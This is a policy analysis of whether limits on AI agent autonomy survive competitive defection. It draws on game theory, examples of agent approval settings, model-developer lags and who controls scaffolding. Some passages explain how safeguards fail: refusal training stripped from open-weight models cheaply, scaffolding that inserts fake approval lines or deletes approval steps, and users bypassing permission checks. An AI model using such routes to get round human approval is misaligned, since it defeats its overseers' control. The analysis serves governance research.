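# Whether restraint on autonomous AI agents can hold when one defector is enough to break it

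## How one defector can undo restraint on AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, visiting websites, editing files and sending messages. A chatbot only returns text and leaves any action to the person reading it. Agents sell because the less supervision they need, the more work their owners get out of them. Low supervision also makes them dangerous, since nobody may be watching when an agent deletes the wrong database. Some companies and governments therefore limit how freely their agents act, or how fast they build more capable ones.

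Limits on AI agents cost companies money. When one company drops a limit, its competitors lose customers and may drop it too, even if they would all have preferred that everyone keep it. Fishing quotas, oil cartels and arms treaties can fail in the same way, and the slowdown that US AI companies attempted in the second half of 2026 faced the same threat.

### What makes an agent autonomous

An autonomous agent here means an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and with little or no human approval along the way. Researchers have never agreed on what counts as an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the confusion back to the 1970s and note that people now use the word for programs that call a tool, pursue a multi-step goal by themselves, or adapt over time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks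 on your behalf". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. The definition used here focuses on independence because that is what matters for judging restraint.

Autonomy differs from capability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers mean it to operate without user involvement, and they argue that developers choose it. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. A firm can therefore limit autonomy without building a weaker model, but it can also raise autonomy again by changing a setting, which makes this kind of limit easy to abandon.

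Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role. An operator plans and directs while the agent helps on request. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives preferences and advice while the agent leads. An approver steps in only when the agent reaches something it cannot settle alone, such as a login page or an action with serious consequences. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates agents that companies build for their own use, adopts these levels and pairs the higher ones with stricter controls.

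In practice an assessor can look at task length, permissions and points of human approval.

Task length is the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. The nonprofit METR tests AI models and publishes a "time horizon" for each, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that the model is expected to finish half the time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes in 2025. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and the time an agent spends running is usually several times shorter. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and in November it published its next round of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*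 (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, though the models remain weaker than people at work that calls for judgment.

At that pace, task length grows tenfold in a year. A rule that a person must approve each step holds an agent back only a little when it can do an hour's work, but a great deal when it can do a week's, so the temptation to drop the rule grows even if the rule stays the same. Agents are still far from reliable on longer tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figure that its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

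Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the settings that control what Claude Code, the company's coding agent, may do without approval. In manual mode, the software asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A looser mode allows file edits without approval. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead of the user. The loosest mode runs nearly everything without asking, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines.

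An agent's settings don't show how often people actually step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that new users of Claude Code let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted work stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth and did not jump when new models came out, which Anthropic took as a sign that the models could already handle more independence than people were giving them. Across Anthropic's wider traffic, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person in the loop. Claude classified those calls, and the data cover only one company's customers, so the percentages are rough.

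### Four kinds of restraint

Restraint is a limit that an actor keeps on how autonomous its agents are, or on how fast it develops and releases them, even though dropping the limit would benefit the actor in the short run. By this definition, a company that holds back a model because the model is bad is not showing restraint. A defector is an actor that drops a restraint others keep, or never adopts it. The term does not imply blame, and it can apply to a firm that never signed an agreement.

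A developer slows training by postponing its next model or putting less computing power into it. Outsiders can see very little of this. Competitors may not learn of a breach until the defector has built and released the new model.

Delayed release means that a developer has a model but withholds it from customers, usually because testing or safeguards are unfinished. If the developer releases it early, the breach is public the same day. The restraint applies only to release, so the developer may still use the model inside the company.

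With capped permissions, customers can use the agent, but it cannot reach certain things, such as payments or live databases. Required human approval lets the agent reach them once a person has signed off. An agent can have one limit without the other. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs all day unsupervised with only a calculator, so it has a lot of autonomy but little power to act.

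Caps and approval rules can weaken even when no company defects, because customers can loosen them. In Anthropic's study, the rise from 20% to over 40% came from users changing their settings while manual approval was still the default in Claude Code.

Then, on August 14, 2026, the company made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, with the automated check replacing the person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the reasons. Users had been approving 97% of the requests they saw, though that figure alone proves little because most requests are harmless. In an experiment that gives better evidence, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one request had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command. They caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check caught 89% of the same commands.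 Teams that adopted auto mode also shipped about 25% more code changes.

Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison, and the teams that chose auto mode may already have been busier. Even so, a gain anywhere near 25% is a strong reason to stop asking for approval, and any competitor can see it. The experiment also raises the question of whether a limit protects anybody, which should come before the question of whether it will hold. If people approve six out of seven dangerous commands, a firm that replaces their approval with a better check gives up a nominal restraint and may improve safety. The invented market that follows assumes that approval works.

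### Five firms and one defection

In a hypothetical market, five firms called Ash, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm sell coding agents to businesses. Each firm makes its agent wait for a person's approval before any action with serious consequences, and each earns $20 million a month.

Suppose that a firm which drops the approval rule takes $3 million of monthly profit from every firm that still has it, because its agents work through the night. Suppose also that each firm without the rule causes accidents, and that the resulting distrust and clean-up cost all five firms $2 million a month apiece, since the public does not much care whose agent it was. Monthly profits then look like this, in millions of dollars:

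| Firms that have dropped the rule | Profit of a firm that keeps it | Profit of a firm that has dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | – |
| 1 | 15 | 30 |
| 2 | 10 | 25 |
| 3 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 15 |
| 5 | – | 10 |

Elm drops the rule and goes from 20 to 30. The other four fall to 15 without having done anything.

Customers move first. Ash's clients ask why its agent sits idle until someone comes in at nine, and some of them leave. Investors come next. Ash has to raise money while Elm is growing faster, so it raises less, on worse terms. Then staff start to leave for Elm, because engineers like working on the product that is pulling ahead and Elm's shares now look like the better bet. Fear can also make a firm drop the rule before its own losses force it to. Dogwood could live with 15, but it expects Ash to give way soon, which would leave Dogwood with 10, so it drops the rule now. By the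 end all five firms have dropped the rule and each earns 10, including Elm.

Grey and Segerie (2025) describe the same sequence for safety testing in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. One company cuts its testing to ship sooner, which improves its expected position and worsens everyone else's. The others do the same, and all of them end up in roughly the positions they held before, spending less on safety than they would like. They also say that speed is so valuable because of rewards such as market share, the best staff and the chance to set industry standards.

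In game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, the five firms are the players (in other cases the players might be states). A payoff is what a player ends up with, here its monthly profit. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, taking what the others do as fixed. If no other firm has dropped the rule, a firm gets 20 by keeping it and 30 by dropping it. If one other firm has dropped it, those figures are 15 and 25. Each further defection lowers both by 5, so dropping the rule always yields 10 more and is always the best response. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player is making its best response, so no player gains by changing course alone. The only equilibrium in this market is for every firm to drop the rule, although each would earn twice as much if they all kept it.

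The rule lasted even a month because the firms are in a repeated game, where the same players face the same choice over and over and can react to what the others did last time. Elm has to consider what its rivals will do next month. If all four follow at once, Elm gains 10 for one month and then earns 10 less than before in every later month. The present value of those losses depends on Elm's discount factor, the weight from 0 to 1 that it gives to next month's money relative to this month's. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later losses come to 90 in today's money, so defecting to gain 10 is foolish. If Elm expects to run out of cash within weeks, its factor may be more like 0.3, in which case the losses come to about 4 and defecting looks sensible. Slow rivals also help a defector, because it earns 30 in each month they take to react.

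A promise does not change any number in the table. Grey and Segerie argue that a company may sincerely mean to keep its safety standards and still be unable to promise it credibly, because its shareholders will press it to cut corners once a competitor pulls ahead. Free-riding makes the problem worse. Elm gets 30 only because four other firms are still holding back, so the more the others hold back, the more a firm can gain by defecting.

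Competition does not have to undo restraint. Drug companies compete fiercely but seldom race each other to the bottom on safety. Grey and Segerie attribute this to regulators who refuse unsafe drugs, heavy liability, and customers who want proven products. Liability would also help in the five-firm market, where each defector's accidents cost $10 million a month in total and the defector pays only $2 million of that. If Elm had to pay the full cost, its monthly gain from defecting first would fall from $10 million to $2 million, and a modest fine would remove the rest.

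### Number and difference

A shared limit can fail because there are too many firms, which is the cause people often cite, or because the firms differ from each other. The two causes have different remedies.

The more firms there are, the more likely it is that at least one will break the limit, even if each firm is just as trustworthy. Suppose each has a 95% chance of keeping the limit for a year, and that they decide independently. The chance that all of them keep it is about 77% with five firms and 36% with twenty.

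If four of the five firms are steady, each with a 99% chance of holding, and Elm is in trouble, with a 50% chance, the chance that all five hold is 48%. A merger between Ash and Birch would raise that to 49%. Getting Elm to 99% as well, perhaps by fixing its finances, would raise the overall chance to 95%.

In both calculations, the limit ends as soon as one party leaves. That is true of a weakest-link game, where the lowest contribution determines everyone's result, but in many markets a limit can survive one exit.

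Firms differ in capability and tolerance of risk as well as in money. A firm with a second-rate model can win customers by letting it run unattended, which the leader has less need to do. A firm whose managers expect accidents to cost a tenth of what its rivals expect will think some risks worth taking that its rivals do not. Any of these differences can exist among three firms and be absent among thirty.

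An assessor who wants to know whether a particular limit on AI agents will hold can therefore work through these questions, in this order, because most of the answers feed the ones after them:

1. Whose decision sets how autonomous the agent is: the company that trained the model, the one that built the product, or the customer who runs it?
2. How many actors are able to break the limit?
3. Does one breach do most of the damage, or does the harm grow with each defector?
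4. If one breach is not enough, how many actors have to hold back for the limit to be worth having?
5. How likely is it that one of them honestly misjudges the risk and goes ahead?
6. For those who see the risk clearly, does staying in pay better than leaving?
7. Which firm is the likeliest to leave first?
8. Once it has left, when do the others follow?
9. Would the limit be safer with fewer actors?
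10. What sort of agreement could lose a member and carry on?

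## Finding whose decision sets an agent's autonomy

Only the company that trains a model can slow its training or delay its release. It is harder to tell who decides whether an agent's permissions are capped or its actions need approval. An agent that pays invoices for a furniture importer may use one company's model, bought through a second company and built into a third company's software, and the importer's accounts clerk can often change the settings. A shared limit on such agents might therefore need the cooperation of three firms or of several thousand.

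### The chain from developer to user

A language model only produces text. To pay an invoice, it writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool, such as "make a payment", and gives the supplier and the amount. Separate software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. That software, the scaffolding (many engineers call it a harness), contains the agent's tools, memory and permissions. If payments require approval, the scaffolding shows each request to a person and waits for a yes before paying. Anyone who can edit the scaffolding can delete that step, and the model will go on writing requests as before.

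A frontier developer is a company whose models are at or near the highest capability available. It may write its own scaffolding and sell a finished agent, or it may sell bare access to the model, directly or through a cloud company. Some developers publish a model's weights, its trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run it. This is called an open-weight model. The deployer is the firm or public body that puts the agent to work.

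| Party | What it can forbid | How others get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Any use of its model, or some requests through trained refusals | Use another model, or retrain an open-weight one |
| Seller of access | Customers, countries or uses that its terms exclude | Buy from another seller |
| Scaffolding builder | Actions its software will not carry out, or not without approval | Write different scaffolding |
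| Deployer | Access to accounts, data and money; changes to settings by staff | Staff use a private account |
| User | Single actions, by refusing approval or interrupting | – |

### Who holds the settings in deployed agents

Very few companies appear to decide how much autonomy agents have. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, based on public material. Nearly all of them ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini.

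Yet products with similar models had different approval rules. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as a checkout. In Comet, a web browser from the search company Perplexity, the built-in agent works alone once the user has given it a task. HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, lets the customer decide. Approval is on by default when a business sets up an agent, but an agent that starts automatically, say when a record changes, can run without it. OpenAI can enforce its checkout rule because it controls the model, the scaffolding and the hosted computer the agent works on. Most other vendors control only some of those parts.

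Many firms build their own agents instead of buying them from vendors. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combines a survey of deployed agents with 20 case studies. In the case studies, 17 of the 20 teams used closed models and 17 wrote their own scaffolding. Of the surveyed agents, 68% ran fewer than ten steps before a person had to step in, and 47% ran fewer than five. The teams chose those limits themselves, mostly because longer runs went wrong too often. These limits are not restraint in the sense used here, because the firms would not yet have benefited from dropping them. An assessor who mistakes them for restraint will not expect the same firms to drop them when agents become reliable enough.

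Users loosen the restrictions on agents further. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, nearly half of the product's active command-line users had written a standing rule that in practice let the agent run any command without asking.

Still, those users were choosing among options that Anthropic set. The automated check that became the default in August sets aside the users' broadest standing rules, and a company's administrator can set one mode for all staff or turn the automated one off. So a developer has a good deal of control over a finished agent it sells, such as Claude Code, but much less over agents that other firms build on its model, such as a bank's in-house agent that runs on Claude. Anthropic says it cannot reliably group the requests arriving from a customer's software into sessions, and it cannot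 see whether a person reviews the result afterwards.

### How much scaffolding adds

If agents worked well only inside scaffolding that a few firms knew how to write, those firms could impose limits on everyone else. Researchers test how much the scaffolding matters by running one model under several scaffolds and comparing the scores.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI under three scaffolds, with three attempts at each of 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general office-assistant work such as browsing and reading files. One scaffold was a plain loop of reasoning and acting, another split the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third made the model write out a plan before using any tools. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points when attempts spoiled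 by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when they were counted as failures. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by only 6 points. The plain loop also had somewhat different tools from the other two scaffolds, which may account for part of the gap.

In coding, the choice of scaffold usually makes less difference. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, gave two models 50 command-line tasks under three open-source scaffolds and found differences of 0 to 8 points, nearly all of which could be due to chance. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models under three scaffolds each on 642 repairs to real software. The best and worst scaffolds were 0.9 points apart for one model, 1.7 for another and 7.5 for the weakest model. METR (2026) compared its general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own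 models. It found no significant difference in the length of task that Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 could finish.

Scaffolding greatly changes what an agent costs to run. Vats and Golev measured up to a 40-fold difference in tokens, the chunks of text that sellers bill for, per solved task. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, using a public leaderboard that covers 18 models, found cases where switching scaffold made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. The leaderboard mostly pairs one general scaffold with others designed for particular tests, so the biggest savings may not carry over to ordinary work. But even a tenfold saving would lead people to leave agents running overnight.

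Those coding results contribute to an argument that control is shifting from scaffolding builders to model developers, because better models need less help to do the same work. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects figures that seem to support this for SWE-bench, an older test of software repairs. Across scaffolds, scores ranged from 34% to 54% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73% to 78% for the later Opus 4 and 4.5. A scaffold of about 100 lines of Python scored within a point of a far larger one.

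Part of that narrowing is arithmetic, because a model that already solves three tasks in four has less room to improve. Counting failures is fairer. The best scaffold removed 30% of the failures that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had under the worst one, against 16% for Opus, a drop of about half rather than the nearly four-fifths suggested by the raw ranges. The narrowing may also be particular to coding. Starace predicted before collecting any data that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but on the harder questions the strongest Anthropic model gained most from the elaborate scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly models rank under different scaffolds. The measure was 0.85 for a test of reproducing research results and 0.15 for a test of web browsing, though the uncertainty around the lower figure is large.

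More seriously, the argument treats ability and permission as one thing. If a strong model does need hardly any scaffolding, a firm that dislikes its vendor's approval step can replace the vendor with 100 lines of Python and lose almost nothing. The better the model, the less a careful scaffolding builder can restrain anyone. Some developers are deliberately working towards this. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes training a model on many different tool formats so that its skills carry over from one scaffold to another. The developer gains a say over who gets the model at all.

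Gundlach and colleagues suggest how developers could regain more than that. A developer can train a model inside its own scaffolding and adjust the two together until neither works as well with anything else. Removing an approval step would then reduce performance. They offer this as speculation, based on how well Claude models did in Claude Code on one benchmark. METR's comparison for Opus 4.5 does not support it. For now, an assessor should assume that scaffolding is replaceable for coding and check whether it is for other tasks.

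### What developers can do upstream, and how it fails

A developer's bluntest option is to withhold its model, but that stops only the work that needs that particular model. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Anthropic's Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks and the open-weight Kimi K3, from the Chinese startup Moonshot, solved 97.5%. On the 51 hardest tasks, the gap was wider, at 98% against 88%. An investor cited in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expects open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. That is a guess, but most business tasks look more like the benchmark's typical task than its 51 hardest.

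Something close to a trial run took place in June 2026, when US export controls kept Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for more than two weeks. *Meet the American techies who don't care where 'good enough' AI models come from* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) notes that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 soon after the controls began. Z.ai had presumably been preparing the release for months, so the controls did not cause it, but they gave customers a reason to try it. The time gained by withholding a model depends on how long a rival needs to catch up.

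The next option is to train the model to refuse certain requests. This works tolerably while the developer runs the model itself, but anyone can train the refusals out of an open-weight model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that one team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing, and that another needed only about a hundred examples. Researchers have also removed refusals from a closed model through the developer's own retraining service, but the developer can close that service, while it cannot recall a file that people have downloaded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the spread of released weights as irreversible and their safeguards as relatively easy to remove.

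Refusals are also a poor way to limit autonomy, even in closed models. Unlike a request to build a weapon, a request to pay a supplier is not objectionable in itself, and the model cannot check whether the line "approved by Maria in accounts" is true. If the model refused to pay without that line, scaffolding that always inserted it would get around the refusal.

A developer's usage terms can require a human in the loop, but the developer has to notice when a customer ignores them. That is hard for Anthropic because it cannot easily see how its customers' agents are built. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, commenting on Anthropic's misuse reports, adds that a developer sees misuse only of its own models, and that more sophisticated offenders may choose open models or other suppliers to avoid being watched.

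That leaves cutting off the customer, which works if the customer has nowhere else to go. Lindy, a San Francisco startup that sells email and calendar assistants, had alternatives. According to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, Anthropic was Lindy's largest expense, ahead of payroll, and in June 2026 Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, which was ten times cheaper. Lindy left because of price, but a firm can switch providers to avoid a rule in the same way. Nolan (2026) reports that other businesses like open-weight models for the control they give as well as the cost.

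Some firms find it hard to switch models, so a threat to cut them off has some force. Some teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* kept old models running because a new one broke their workflows, and the head of one startup told NPR that fixing a cheaper model's mistakes would cost more than it saved.

Resale weakens the threat of a ban, because Claude reaches customers through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic, and the resellers would have to apply the ban too. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter let a customer reach models from many developers in one place. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the platform handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22, 2026. Among its nine busiest models that week, the Chinese ones handled 111 trillion tokens and the US ones 19 trillion. These numbers leave out everyone who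 buys directly from a developer or a cloud company, so they describe the customers who find switching easiest. Still, they suggest that the 2025 surveys, in which nearly every agent ran on a US model, are going out of date.

Access to a closed model can also let others copy its capabilities. In July 2026 the US government accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by covertly drawing on Anthropic's Fable. Beijing calls such accusations groundless. If the accusation is right, customers' access to a closed model helped produce an open-weight one, and no later ban can reverse that.

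### A worked example: human approval for payments

Suppose governments want a person to approve every payment that an AI agent makes, and consider first a rule that binds model developers.

Paying invoices is routine work that many models can do, so more developers matter than the three that make the best US models. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) lists DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, StepFun and Tencent as the developers of OpenRouter's five busiest models in one October week. Adding Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gives at least eleven developers. Any one of them could refuse to require approval and supply every deployer that wanted to skip it.

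If all eleven developers agree to the rule, they can build the approval step into their own finished products, as OpenAI has done for checkouts. With customers that write their own scaffolding, they can only put the rule in their terms and hope it is followed. A deployer that has already downloaded an open-weight model needs nothing more from any of them. The number of actors able to break the rule is therefore the number of firms with a payments agent, not eleven.

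A rule on deployers has to hold across many firms. Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 firms run such agents and each independently has a 1% chance of dropping the approval step in a given year. On average, 50 firms would breach the rule, and the chance that none would is practically zero. Many would break the rule without deciding to. Deloitte found that about 80% of the organisations it surveyed lacked mature governance for agents, such as clear boundaries on which decisions need human approval. However, each breach mainly puts the defector's own money at risk, and a regulator or auditor can check a firm's payment records, which a model developer cannot do.

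Rules that bind scaffolding vendors would cover shoppers and small businesses that buy a finished product, but not firms like the 17 in 20 that wrote their own scaffolding.

Banks and card companies are outside this chain, but every payment passes through one of them, and they could hold any payment by an agent until a person confirmed it on a separate device. The deployer cannot edit the bank's software. But the bank would have to know that an agent was paying, and Staufer and colleagues found that six of their 30 agents present themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would. A bank could get around this by giving agents their own accounts with low limits. When a restricted action has to pass through one of a few outside parties, it may be better to place the rule with them than with anyone who builds or runs the agent.

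### Choosing the layer

The payments example suggests a test that an assessor can apply to any limit. The assessor starts with the user and asks whether the user could break the limit even if everyone higher up the chain kept it. If so, that layer decides, and its members are the possible defectors. If not, the assessor moves up one layer and asks the same question. Whatever developers have already released counts as available, since they cannot take it back.

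For payments by businesses, the accounts clerk cannot pay anyone if the employer locks the settings. The employer, as deployer, can still break the limit by building its own scaffolding around an open-weight model, so deployers decide how autonomous these agents are. A shopper who wants an agent to buy things unasked usually cannot write one, and could not get one if every vendor required approval. Vendors therefore decide for consumer shopping agents, at least until a free tool becomes easy enough for anyone to install.

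Suppose instead that only two or three unreleased models can complete a week-long research task. If their developers all withhold them, no deployer can run the task at any level of autonomy, so the assessor should analyse the developers. This conclusion holds only while those developers keep their lead. Once an open-weight model can do the task, anyone who can download it can decide how autonomously to run it, so the assessor needs to repeat the test whenever a strong open-weight model comes out.

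## Counting the actors able to break the restraint

Once an assessor knows which layer decides, they can count its members. If deployers decide, as they do for payment agents, every firm that runs such agents counts, and there may be thousands. If developers decide, the number is much smaller, but it grows with the length of the limit. A developer seven months behind the leaders can break a twelve-month limit on their best agents but not a three-month one.

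Counting developers takes four steps:

1. Fix the capability that the limit covers.
2. List every developer that already has it, including those that have not released it.
3. Add every developer whose lag is shorter than the limit. Lag is the time an actor needs to match the capability of the current leader.
4. Merge developers that do not decide independently, and add any government that can overrule them.

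### What the limit covers and how long it lasts

The number of actors able to break the restraint can depend more on which capability is restrained than on anything else. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. The developers of those models could break a limit on agents that do such work without having to catch up first. Far fewer actors could break a limit on something only the best models can do. Suppose the leading developers have agents that can finish a week-long research project unsupervised, and agree to withhold them.

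If the leaders stop completely, a follower that works at their usual speed can catch them during the stop only if its lag is shorter than the stop. A slowdown of the same length uses up less of their lead. Leaders that work at half speed for a year lose six months of progress, so the same follower can catch them in that year only if its lag is under six months.

Some rules stay in force far longer than they delay the leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model to help build better ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five. Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, stresses that both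 numbers are very uncertain. If they are roughly right, an assessor should compare each follower's lag with a delay of two to five months, even if the rule stays in force for years.

### How far behind the followers are

Testers measure a lag by scoring a follower's new model and looking up when a leader first scored as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) does this with an index of difficult tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did. By June, Anthropic's Fable 5 had scored 60. The lag measures how long ago a leader scored 51, so Z.ai might need more or less than 3.4 months to reach 60.

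The research group Epoch AI compares US and Chinese models in this way and collects its results for open-weight models in *Open-weight models*. CAISI, a testing centre in the US Commerce Department, evaluates individual Chinese models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how far the leading open-weight models trail the frontier in that skill.

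| Measured by | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, overall, since 2023 | 7 on average (from 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, overall, January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall, April 2026 | about 8 |
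| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GLM-5.2, overall, June 2026 | 3.4 |

Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months. The lowest was measured at a follower's release, when its lag is smallest, and the lag then grows until the follower's next model. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the US lead at six to nine months in November 2026. It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven more recently, while Epoch AI's overall figure for open-weight models rose from about three months in October 2025 to four the following spring.

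Some observers have concluded that the gap has nearly closed. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote in July that the lead had apparently shrunk to weeks after Moonshot and Alibaba released new models. In October, however, Epoch AI still found the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in hacking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top US and Chinese models as almost completely closed, and The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the figure as 2.7%. That figure is a difference in test scores, which bunch together when a test becomes too easy for all the models. It could represent two weeks of progress or eight months, and the rule requires a gap measured in months.

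An assessor should use the measure closest to the capability at issue, which for a limit on agents that can break into computers means the hacking figures. These can differ from the overall figures in either direction. Epoch AI puts open-weight models further behind in hacking than overall, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was at most seven months behind in AISI's hacking tests and about eight months behind overall in CAISI's tests. No measure closely matches a week-long research project, so four to eight months is a fair range.

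### The list in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead frontier AI development. Sebastian Mallaby also counted three frontier labs in mid-2026, in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's estimate from November that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". All three therefore count as able to break a six-month limit. If a limit lasts six weeks and covers something only one of them has built, that company may be the only actor able to break it.

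Meta and Elon Musk's xAI come next among US developers. Published estimates of capability lags mostly compare countries, or open-weight models with closed ones, so an assessor has to estimate the lag for these two firms separately, and three months is a reasonable guess.

There is good evidence that four Chinese developers are within a year of the leaders. Testers have estimated how far models from Z.ai and DeepSeek trail the leaders, and Moonshot and Alibaba released the models that caused the alarm in July. The evidence is weaker for Xiaomi, Tencent, StepFun and MiniMax. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, reports that Xiaomi has a model with more than a trillion parameters, but size is a poor guide to ability. The usual estimate of China's lag is for its best model at any given time, and most Chinese firms are further behind.

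Developers in other countries add little to the count. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it, which would put it ahead of open-weight models from firms such as France's Mistral. Mistral might count under a one-year limit, but probably not under a six-month one.

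| Length of a full stop | Developers that count | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google; perhaps Meta and xAI | 3–5 |
| 6 months | Those five; Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba if their lag is nearer four months than eight | 5–9 |
| 12 months | Those nine; perhaps Xiaomi, Tencent, StepFun and MiniMax | 9–13 |

Counting only public models misses those that developers withhold. OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026 (Parrack, 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*), so its public models that month understated what it had. Withheld models also change how far behind other firms are. A firm seven months behind the leaders' released models is nine months behind a model that a leader finished two months ago and withheld, unless the firm is also withholding a model.

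A distant follower also has less time to break a limit than a close one, so the two should not be counted equally. Suppose each developer has a 95% chance of keeping the limit through a year in which it is able to break it, and that they decide independently. If all nine developers in the last row's firm list could break a twelve-month limit from the first day, the chance that all of them would keep it is 63%. But a developer three months behind can break it only in the last nine months, and one seven months behind only in the last five. Counting only the months in which each firm could defect gives 74 firm-months instead of 108, and the chance that all nine keep the limit rises to 73%. For a three-month limit, where only the three leaders count, the chance is 96%.

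### When lags change during the limit

The table assumes that followers keep their usual pace after the leaders stop. They might slow down, because some of them learn from the leaders' models and cannot learn from a model that nobody outside the company that built it can use. The essay *America First* similarly speculates that pacing US labs would probably slow open models elsewhere too.

Followers also have less computing power. Parrack puts the US advantage over China at about nine to one, and Wang at about seven to one. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. If a Chinese developer had no leader to follow and worked at the slower pace, a seven-month lag would become about 13 months, too long for a twelve-month count, while a four-month lag would become less than eight months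 and still fall within it.

Stealing model weights could shorten an actor's lag to almost nothing, however far behind its own researchers are. Parrack warns that if China stole the weights of US models or trained its own models on their outputs, it could close much or all of the US lead overnight. Parrack also argues, citing a 2024 study by the think tank RAND, that the labs are not on course to protect themselves against a state. Anthropic gave the security of its weights as one of the main reasons for delaying its next model by at least six weeks.

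### Merging actors that decide together

Listing actors by brand name makes the list too long. Z.ai used to be Zhipu AI and calls its models GLM, so one company can appear under three names. Google and Google DeepMind are also one actor. Nearly all of the 30 agent products in Staufer and colleagues' index were built on models from three developers. For a limit on model releases, those three developers are the ones to count.

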